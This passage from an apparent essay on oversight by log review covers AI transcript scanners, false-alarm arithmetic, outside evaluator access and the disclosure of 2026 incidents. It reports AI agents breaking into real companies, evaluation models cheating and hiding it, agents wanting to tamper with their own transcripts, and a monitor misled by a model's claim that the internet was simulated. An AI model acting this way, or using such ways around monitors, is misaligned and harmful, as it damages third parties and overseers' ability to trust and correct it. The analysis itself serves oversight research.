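Narrower questions look more promising. Participants who tested a specific risk fixed the fault in 26 of 40 attempts, compared with 2 of the other 31. The better programmers may have been more likely to think of a specific test, so the gap doesn't show how much the same test would help weaker programmers. But it suggests that the agency should ask reviewers a question like "does any month include back pay?" instead of whether the decision looks right.

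Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm's advice when they had to commit to a preliminary judgement before seeing it. The agency could also hide the risk score and the refusal until the reviewer has worked out what the household should receive. This would take longer than six minutes for many claims, so it might suit a small random sample better than the full 600.

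The agency could measure its recognition rate by using the researchers' method of planting known faults among the entries its reviewers read. Suppose the reviewers recognise 30 of 60 planted faults. If they also find 6 real faults in a random sample of 600 of the week's 10,000 decisions, the sample probably contained about 12, and the full week about 200. That estimate would be far more useful to a director than a report of six errors. But it is reliable only if real faults are as easy to recognise as planted ones, and the agency can plant only the kinds of fault it already knows about.

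## Whether AI readers make up for the limits of human readers

An AI reader could go through all 10,000 of the benefits agency's weekly log entries, not just the 600 that its two reviewers open. The agency can also give it the rules on housing support, which might make up for a reviewer's gaps in knowledge. But the agency would need to know how often the AI reader is wrong.

### From a question to a tested scanner

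The log-analysis guide by Dubois and colleagues uses *scanner* to mean any automated method of detecting a pattern in logs. The simplest scanners look for fixed words or codes. Others, called AI readers here, give a language model the log and a question about it. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes free software that AISI helped to build for this. The software can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel.

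The guide's running example is a set of 40 hacking challenges on which AI agents scored worse than expected. The last column of the table shows the same steps applied to the benefits agency.

| Step | The guide's example | The benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Check whether the scores reflect the agents' real ability | Find out whether the system refuses valid claims |
| 2. Prepare the logs | Put the transcripts in one database and remove incomplete runs | Load the week's 10,000 entries, including any that crashed |
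| 3. Explore them | Read some low-scoring runs, in which agents decline to go on | Ask a caseworker to read 50 refusals and note anything odd |
| 4. Refine the question | Did the agent refuse the task? | Did the system count income that the rules say to ignore? |
| 5. Develop the scanner | Define four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal | Define "yes", "no" and "unclear", with examples and the income rules |
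| 6. Validate it | Compare its labels with a researcher's | Compare its labels with those of caseworkers who haven't seen them |
| 7. Use the results | Count refusals by model, or rerun the refused tasks | Send the flagged entries to the two reviewers |

In the third step, the researchers first searched for words such as "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but found only a few refusals because models refuse in many different words. They then turned to a language model. The benefits agency might instead switch from an AI reader to an ordinary text search. Once somebody knows that the tax register marks back pay with the letter B, the search will find every case more cheaply. The AI reader is more useful for the broader question in the fourth step, where it could find the back-pay fault before anyone has thought of back pay.

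Dubois and colleagues report that AI readers sometimes continue the task in the transcript instead of grading it, miss things in the middle of long texts, or cite passages that aren't there. The guide recommends splitting long logs into pieces, giving examples of what does and doesn't count, and requiring the AI reader to explain each answer and cite the lines it relies on, so that a reviewer can go straight to them.

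Validation measures two things. *Precision* is the share of flags that are right, and *recall* is the share of real cases that the scanner flags. Measuring recall requires people to look at a sample of unflagged entries as well, since they will otherwise never learn what the scanner misses. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

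The guide's refusal scanner scored 0.998 out of 1 on 400 transcripts. But refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and only one researcher labelled the transcripts. The team then refined one definition after studying the results and retested the scanner on the same transcripts, so the retest doesn't measure how well the refinement works on new ones.

### What AI readers have found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, used AI readers to search its old test transcripts for cheating. An agent cheats when, for example, it looks up the answer or fools the automatic grader instead of solving the task. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), several language models read each transcript along with a list of known ways to cheat, the intended solution and the agent's score. Each model returned a confidence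 from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. The published results cover cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

On the same 40 hacking challenges that the guide uses, CAISI found three runs in which GPT-5 had taken a solution from the internet and one in which o3 had. In 5 of the 498 tasks in a bug-fixing test, o4-mini wrote code that satisfied the grader without properly fixing the bug. A person confirmed every successful case, though the tool may have missed others. Someone who read 50 of o4-mini's 498 transcripts at random would have had about a 41% chance of reading at least one of the five.

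CAISI deliberately started with "overzealous" AI readers, which might flag any use of the internet, and narrowed the criteria as people checked the results. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the readers became much more reliable once they had the intended solution, and false alarms also fell when the test instructions stated the rules clearly. The benefits agency would also have to state its rules clearly. If it has never decided whether a Christmas bonus counts as regular income, an AI reader will produce flags that no reviewer can resolve.

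AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* uses transcripts of 6,390 attempts at hacking tasks to find out why agents fail. The agents were built on nine models, and many of the transcripts are as long as a novel. One agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. From the pass rate alone, all of these failures would have looked like lack of skill.

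AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* used an AI reader to search for cheating in a more recent set of hacking tests. Every model had tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI estimated how much the reader missed by testing it on cases that people had already found, and describes its figures as lower bounds. The reader may miss more than the estimate suggests, because people tend to find the obvious cases. AISI still has staff review transcripts by hand before it publishes any measurement of a model's capabilities.

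When AISI asked the models in the same study whether they had done anything prohibited, they did not consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning traces either. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of the trace analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning. An AI reader that sees only a model's reasoning traces or its answers about its conduct will therefore miss much that the model's actions would reveal.

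Other kinds of monitoring can also detect a problem first. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in July 2026 in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, which led to the investigation.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that nobody should trust an agent's test scores without examining how it got them, though they do not claim that log analysis is sufficient. In their main example, an agent acts as an airline's customer service desk and has to follow a written policy. The score is the share of tasks that the agent would complete on all of five attempts. AI readers and manual checks found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as answer keys that contradicted the policy. Without those tasks, the average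 score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that the models averaged only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, which therefore measured almost nothing.

The transcripts also showed differences between models with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash but was roughly four times as likely to let a simulated customer talk it into breaking the policy, which would matter to an airline choosing between them.

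Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that make log-analysis tools, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but anyone can check the faulty tasks. A larger limitation for the benefits agency is that test designers normally know the right answer. The agency's AI reader has only the rules and the log, so it can't find a fact that nobody recorded.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

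Suppose the agency's AI reader catches 90% of the week's ten back-pay faults and wrongly flags 2% of the sound entries.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 200 | 209 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,790 | 9,791 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 209 flags, or about 4%, are right. The AI reader makes few mistakes on any one kind of entry, but sound entries outnumber faulty ones by almost a thousand to one, so even a small error rate on them swamps the real cases. In general,

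$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + a\,(1 - p)}$$

where $r$ is the recall, $a$ the share of sound entries that the reader wrongly flags, and $p$ the share of all entries that are faulty.

This is still a good result for the agency. Its two reviewers can check 209 flags in about 21 of their 60 hours. Even if they recognise only half of the faulty entries they read, each fault now has a 45% chance of being found, compared with 3% under random sampling. They can use the other 39 hours to read roughly 390 randomly chosen unflagged entries, in case they contain faults that nobody thought to ask about.

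But the reviewers will see about 22 sound entries for every faulty one, and they may get used to dismissing flags. If this cut their recognition rate from a half to a tenth, the chance of discovering a fault would fall to 9%. That would still be three times better than before, but the reviewers would miss most of the faults the AI reader had found.

Rarer problems are much harder for an AI reader to flag accurately. At the company that found 6 affected runs among 141,006, a reader with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 1,410 false flags. Even if it caught all six real cases, only one flag in 236 would be right. The agency's two reviewers would need about 24 weeks to check every flag at an hour each, and long transcripts could take longer. For false flags not to outnumber true ones, the reader could make at most one false alarm in about 23,500 sound runs. To be 95% confident that it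 was that accurate, somebody would have to check about 70,000 sound runs and find no false alarms.

The number of false alarms an overseer should accept depends on how the results will be used. Kirgis and colleagues observe that when people search for rare, serious incidents, such as an agent deleting a database, they can easily discard false alarms, so the AI reader should miss as little as possible. Someone who wants to know how common a problem is, or what causes it, has to worry about both false alarms and missed cases. If the benefits agency published its AI reader's raw count, it would report 209 faults for a week that had 10.

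False alarms on this scale also occur in practice. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), AI judges labelled turns in business agents' conversations "grounded" or "ungrounded", roughly meaning whether the record supported what the agent did or said. Two people then checked 60 turns of each kind without seeing the labels. Both confirmed all 60 "grounded" labels, but one confirmed only 32 of the 60 "ungrounded" labels and the other only 30, so about half of those warnings were doubtful. Even if the 60 "grounded" turns were a simple random sample, finding no errors among them would not rule out errors in nearly 5% of the 18,106 turns labelled "grounded", or almost 900.

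### Six days at OpenAI

An investigation in the summer of 2026 relied on AI readers for a far more complicated question. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking exercises. About 1,200 agents that it had meant to keep apart began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders examine the records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

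They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out in a draft that these were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set, covering agents that had used the main message board. In the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes.

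METR gives no average length, and OpenAI redacted some of the numerical detail. If the average was 3 million tokens, a token is about three-quarters of a word, and a person reads 250 words a minute, then reading every transcript once would take

$$\frac{1{,}300 \times 3{,}000{,}000 \times 0.75}{250} = 11.7 \text{ million minutes} = 195{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

At 2,000 working hours a year, three people would need more than 32 years. If the average was only 1 million tokens, they would still need almost 11 years. Both estimates are probably too low, because transcripts contain a lot of code and computer output, which people read slowly. In six ten-hour days, the three investigators could have read one of the 3-million-token transcripts and a fifth of another.

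The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and many of these agents managed other agents. OpenAI provided the computing through free credits, which METR values at roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript. By the third visit, the investigators could process up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, and on the assumptions above, one pass through all the transcripts would take about ten minutes.

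#### Where the AI readers failed

The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR found that this analysis was often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Spot checks were also difficult, because a message or a line of reasoning made little sense without a lot of context. The investigators had to defer substantially to the AI readers.

Some of the AI readers' mistakes were caught. One AI reader left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI readers' summaries also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent under examination. In one case, the summary did not make clear that the agent had done something plainly malicious and deceptive.

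Some results depended heavily on how the investigators phrased the question. They estimate that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and that about 50% met looser criteria that also covered some other ways of cheating. Their search for altered records also missed several cases they already knew about.

METR could not rule out that the AI readers had lied. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that was reading the evidence. The investigators saw no sign of deliberate deception but weren't confident they would have noticed it. They believed a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors they found. They also believed they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI.

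Their most convincing checks were small ones with definite answers. To find out whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, although gaps in individual transcripts reduced the share of activity they could see to a little over 90%. They tested their method of estimating when each action took place against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them.

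#### The terms of access

The investigators also worked under terms that they had agreed with OpenAI.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July 2026, as defined by OpenAI |
| Questions | Seven, including which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed it |
| Out of scope | OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies |
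| Data | Transcripts with raw reasoning, and further datasets on request, but no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms |
| Quotation | No more than 30 extracts of raw reasoning, with the rest paraphrased |
| Payment | None, apart from the free computing |

METR says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. OpenAI commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. They acknowledge that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

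The limit on quotation matters particularly when AI does the reading, because an AI reader's citations are the easiest part of its work for a person to check. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 extracts of raw reasoning, but the public version could include no more than 30, so the public can check only some of them.

### Who checks the AI reader

An overseer who uses an AI reader to check agents may not need an endless series of further AIs to check the reader. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a limited stretch of text is far easier than carrying out a task over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent judge. METR's experience is compatible with this, because its AI readers had to piece together a long story from more than a thousand transcripts. A person also needs to check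 only a sample of a reader's answers, provided the check is a real one.

Human checks can become a formality. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) reports an example from its own study, in which agents solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes gave wrong answers. Rule-based programs, not AI readers, labelled each transcript. One author then reviewed 90 transcripts with the automatic labels visible, and for 67 of them confirmed every label in one step instead of answering each question separately. The reviewer and the program agreed perfectly about which final answers were correct, but all of that agreement came from these one-step confirmations.

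The review still exposed a weak label, which recorded whether an agent had checked the calculator's result. The reviewer and the program agreed on 83% of the transcripts they could compare, but mostly because agents seldom checked and both usually answered no. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} \approx \frac{0.83 - 0.76}{1 - 0.76} \approx 0.29$$

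Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The published counts imply that the program had marked 16 agents as checking, and that the reviewer agreed about only 4. The program counted any repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop.

Two other people then labelled 40 randomly chosen transcripts without seeing any earlier labels. Their labels matched the program's verdict on every final answer, so the one-step confirmations had probably not introduced errors there. Their kappa with each other on whether the agent had checked the calculator was also only 0.29. When two careful people can't agree on an answer, a better AI reader won't help much, and the overseer needs to ask a clearer question.

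AI and human readers can agree much more closely on narrow questions. In *Hippo* (2026), an AI judge decided whether agents that had completed tasks on websites had succeeded only by luck. Two people assessed 200 transcripts and reached a clear verdict on 194. The judge agreed with them on 183 of those (kappa 0.89). But the judge had flagged half the transcripts in that sample. If the benefits agency's AI reader were wrong as often on ordinary entries, it would raise about 570 false flags a week, and the reviewers would spend nearly all their time on them.

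#### Testing for missed faults

The agency also needs to know how many faults its AI reader misses, which is harder than counting false alarms. If the reviewers spend a full week checking 600 randomly chosen unflagged entries and find no faults, almost 50 could still remain, just as when they sample the whole log. The AI reader found 9 faults, so it might have caught 90% of the total or as little as 16%.

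The agency would learn more with less effort by planting faults, a method it could already use to test its reviewers. If it adds 30 entries with known back-pay errors and the AI reader flags 27, the reader's recall for that kind of error is probably between 74% and 97%. The agency would have to repeat the test whenever the reader's underlying model changed, because Dubois and colleagues warn that different models may respond differently to the same instructions. They also list how large a validation sample should be as an open question in the field.

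A second AI reader can reduce the false alarms. Suppose it examines only the 209 flagged entries, with a narrower question, and rejects 90% of the false flags while keeping 90% of the true ones. This would leave reviewers with about 8 real faults and 20 false alarms, which they could check in less than three hours. Extra readers can also help identify unclear rules, since CAISI found that the cases they disagreed on often pointed to one.

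These gains depend on the two readers making different mistakes. If neither takes account of the rule on back pay, the second will repeat the first one's errors. Dubois and colleagues also note that AI graders sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. The agency would do better to get its two readers from different developers, neither of which supplied the risk model. METR's investigators did most of their reading with a single model, made by the company they were investigating.

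## Whether institutions read their logs and disclose what they find

An AI reader helps an overseer only if the institution runs it on the log and discloses what it finds. In the spring of 2026, the AI developer Anthropic had transcripts of its hacking tests, and it had models that could search them. Some of the transcripts recorded Anthropic's models breaking into real companies, but nobody at Anthropic knew until late July.

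### Transcripts that nobody had searched

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that this happened because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests.

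In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, so it attacked a real company with the same name. It took login credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, Python's public package registry. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

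OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Anthropic began reviewing its own transcripts on 23 July and suspended its hacking tests the same day. By 24 July it had found all three intrusions, which occurred in 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic had stored the evidence for about three months before finding it. The two companies that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

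Anthropic says that monitoring the logs in real time and checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. It also says that Anthropic and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone who checked the network traffic every few hours could have stopped most of them partway through. A weekly review would have revealed the April intrusion months earlier, but too late for the 15 systems that installed the package during its hour online.

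Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk tests, sometimes in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. It doesn't give the size of the sample. If Anthropic had picked one run in ten at random, the chance of including at least one of the six runs would have been $1 - 0.9^6$, or about 47%. With one run in a hundred, the chance would have been about 6%.

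### What the first search missed

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that corrected the July account in two ways, the first being the number of incidents. Because Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, it had let AI agents decide where to search, and the agents had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's staff found the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR to examine. The missed set contained a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven runs.

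At least six months passed between that intrusion and its discovery. A company that kept its logs for only six months, the EU AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems, could have deleted the evidence by then.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but finding the four again is a modest test because the people who designed the search already knew what those incidents looked like. Anthropic was also using its own model to look for misconduct by its models.

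Whether anyone noticed the worst incident could have depended on which AI read the logs. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, which reads stored transcripts, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model repeatedly claimed in its reasoning trace that the internet was a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. In the internal research model's case, the trace helped, and the monitor caught the incident only because the model had written down the harm it was causing. An overseer with one monitor would therefore do better to run it twice, once with the trace and once without it.

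Anthropic's second correction changed its interpretation of the transcripts. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model's conduct departs from what its developers intend. It based that description on what Claude had written in its reasoning. By September, its researchers had edited the evidence in the transcript and restarted Mythos 5 from various points. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in its models, and says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

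A mistake in setting up a test is arguably less damaging to a company that sells AI models than a fault in the models. The July interpretation was therefore more comfortable for Anthropic, although the company blames haste and publicly withdrew the claim within six weeks. It also released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis. Outsiders can't check the analysis of the other incidents until Anthropic releases those transcripts too.

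Staff can also dismiss what a search finds. Anthropic trains its models partly on automatically graded tasks, and its monitors flag tasks on which a model can earn a high score by cheating. In the August post, Anthropic says human reviewers sometimes dismissed these flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Staff were also creating new tasks faster than the company could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using.

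### When it pays not to look

Anthropic's search took two days, but a search can cost an institution much more than staff time and computing. If the benefits agency looks for wrongly refused claims and finds thousands, it has to either pay them or hide what it found, a choice it can avoid by never looking.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agency's log contains evidence of such a fault. A search would cost £50,000, and putting the fault right would cost £2 million. If the agency doesn't search and an outsider exposes the fault, it will lose £10 million. An agency that considers only its own money, and would pay if it found the fault, will search only if

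$$q \times p \times L > c + q \times D$$

where $p$ and $L$ are again the chance of exposure and the loss from it, $q$ is the chance that the fault exists, $c$ the cost of searching and $D$ the cost of putting the fault right. The right-hand side is £50,000 plus 20% of £2 million, or £450,000. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the left-hand side is only £200,000 and the agency is better off not knowing. It gains from searching only once the chance of exposure passes 22.5%.

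AI readers reduce $c$, but in this example even a free search would not be worthwhile for the agency unless the chance of exposure was above 20%. Most of the cost comes from what the agency would have to do about what it found.

A competitor's disclosure can make exposure more likely, because victims, journalists and regulators start to ask whether other companies have the same problem. This fits the timing of Anthropic's review but doesn't establish a motive. Anthropic says the review was a response to what happened at OpenAI, and its later conduct counts against a purely cynical explanation. Two of the three companies affected didn't know they had been broken into, so Anthropic might have kept quiet without being caught. Instead it began notifying all three on 27 July, three days after finding the intrusions, and published an account on 30 July.

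### Findings that stay inside one organisation

An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. The 84 days between the event and the report include the delay before OpenAI learned of the access and the delay before it told the government, and an outsider can estimate both from these dates.

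| Incident | From the event to the developer's discovery | From discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, intrusion in January | 182 to 242 days | 9 to 39 days, to the public |
| Anthropic, intrusion in April | 85 to 114 days | 6 days, to the public |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days, to the government |

Better reading of the logs could shorten the first delay but not the second, which began when the developer already knew about the incident. Some delay at that stage is reasonable, since a company has to find out what its agent did before it can give a useful account. Anthropic's July report shows that a fast account can be wrong. But the government could have begun its own inquiries with a short notice that gave only the date, the portal and the fact that an agent had opened files there.

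A legal deadline for reporting incidents might help, depending on when the reporting period starts. If it starts when a company learns of an incident, it never starts for a company that doesn't read its logs. A stricter rule could start the period when a reasonable search of the company's existing records would have revealed the incident. Regulators would then have to decide how much searching is reasonable, which would be hard without knowing what companies of a similar size already search for.

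Sometimes two organisations each hold part of the record. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week passed after OpenAI's agents first misbehaved before OpenAI realised that its own models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Hugging Face's forensic analysis identified about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, so the company could see what the attacker had done to its systems, but OpenAI held the transcripts that identified the attacker. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had a similar effect. Each had records that could have revealed the open internet connection, but by Anthropic's account neither knew the connection was open.

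Vaughan's structural secrecy covers cases like these, in which the division of work keeps people from knowing what is going on, but not a deliberate decision to say nothing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* carries a Reuters account of OpenAI agents that hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. Reuters says OpenAI chose not to disclose the incident until the news agency made it public in early September. Outsiders have no way to count undisclosed incidents that journalists didn't find.

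### Evidence in the hands of the accuser

A person can also know that a record exists, need it urgently and still be unable to get it. The best-known British example involves Horizon, an accounting system with no AI in it, which the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch liable for it. Over about sixteen years, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

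Fujitsu, which built and ran the system, kept an archive of branch transactions that an investigator could have compared with the disputed accounts. The Post Office's contract gave it an annual allowance of requests for extracts, and Fujitsu charged for more. Sub-postmasters could not search the archive themselves and had to rely on the Post Office, which was accusing them, to request the data. The Post Office therefore had to use up part of its allowance, or pay a fee, to get evidence that might weaken its own case.

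English criminal courts also presumed that a computer had been working properly unless someone produced evidence that it had not. The sub-postmasters therefore needed evidence that Horizon was at fault, and much of that evidence was in the archive.

In December 2019 the High Court ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, it repeatedly noted that nothing suggested the Post Office had obtained the archive data for the prosecution. Legislation quashed hundreds more convictions in 2024.

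The sub-postmasters' immediate difficulty was getting the data at all, so a hash chain would not have protected them. They needed a right to obtain their own branches' records, free of charge, from someone other than the Post Office. A benefits agency could build a right of access into its complete log by sending each refused household its own entry with the refusal letter. The household in entry 2,311 would then see the January figure of £1,690 on the day it lost its benefit. It would still need advice to understand the rest of the entry, and it would not learn why the limit had changed.

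Courts can order an institution to hand over that kind of explanation. According to Cofone, the March 2026 order in the nH Predict case required UnitedHealth to produce documents including its policies, training materials, employee performance records and details of how its internal AI review board worked. A complete log would contain each forecast and refusal, but very little of this material. The performance records, for example, could show whether managers marked down staff who departed from the forecasts.

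The order covered specific kinds of document, for specific parties, on specific conditions, and did not require the company to publish its source code. Cofone takes this as proof that ordinary legal procedure can bring out the important facts without exposing everything. The case supports him, but it also shows how slow the procedure is. Patients had to sue, and UnitedHealth had fought for years over what it had to disclose. Other patients and the public do not automatically see documents that a company gives its opponents in a lawsuit.

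### Readers from outside

An outside reader with regular access could examine the records before anyone sues. They would not have to pay to correct the faults they found, so that cost would not deter them from looking in the way it deters the benefits agency. How well this worked would depend on the terms of access.

Anthropic agreed to several different sets of terms for outside reviews in 2026. Under the earliest, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR and saw only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could remove any part of the review or stop its publication, but did neither. The reviewers made minor edits in response to Anthropic's comments and changed none of their conclusions.

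The veto still reduces what a reader can learn from the review. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews and vetoes the three that aren't favourable. The public sees only the other seven, and each reviewer can truthfully state that the company redacted nothing. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but readers can't rule it out from a published review.

In October Anthropic adopted a system of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for a period. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated report, describes three tiers. In the highest, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's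 August risk report.

| Arrangement | What the outsider may see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the August risk report | The internal report only | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part |
| METR's assessment of research speed | Data on training, computing and unreleased models, plus staff interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say that it had |
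| First tier | Material for a narrow investigation | The evaluator needs approval to publish |
| Second tier | More information | The evaluator can publish without approval, but must accept redactions, which it may challenge publicly |
| Third tier | Roughly what internal risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Similar to the second tier, and Anthropic cannot veto findings on risks, incidents or practices |

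The right to challenge a redaction in public may be more useful than it sounds. The evaluator can't reveal what the company removed, but it can say that the passage was important and that it disagreed with the decision, so journalists and legislators know what to ask about. The restriction on model architecture is easier to defend than the one on legally privileged information, because a company may involve lawyers early in its response to an incident, and some of the most useful internal discussion could then become privileged.

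#### How much the public can check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, shows what outside access can achieve and how much of the evidence can remain hidden. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

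METR's access changed what the public knew. Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 on its own index in one model's technical documentation. METR estimated 1.9 on the same index and explained that its figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released. METR also used its access to discount some evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considered these ratings very weak evidence, partly because staff had put little effort into answering the informal polls.

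Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Readers can't interpret that evidence for themselves, and METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

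Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

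His argument is plausible for evidence about what speeds up research. It would be much weaker for a transcript of a break-in or a table of error rates, which would not help anyone train a better model. Even where the argument holds, it justifies withholding the evidence only from competitors. A government body or a second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality terms could still review it, as in Cofone and Strandburg's differentiated disclosure. A second opinion would be especially useful here because the first readers were uncertain.

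METR's separate investigation of the four intrusions may show how the newer terms work when the subject is misconduct. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The agreement was initially for eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it. If it began when Anthropic announced it on 9 September, the eight weeks ended in early November. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. The report on research speed, published on 5 November, is from a different project.

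#### Dependence, capacity and security

Outside readers who need an invitation have reasons to be tactful. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that its work depends on strong relationships with companies and that this affected how it designed the exercise, including by leading it to offer participants a "silent exit option". METR also left out some details that supported its main claims, without marking each omission, because it judged them not important enough to its conclusions. It kept control of the final text and gave the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval.

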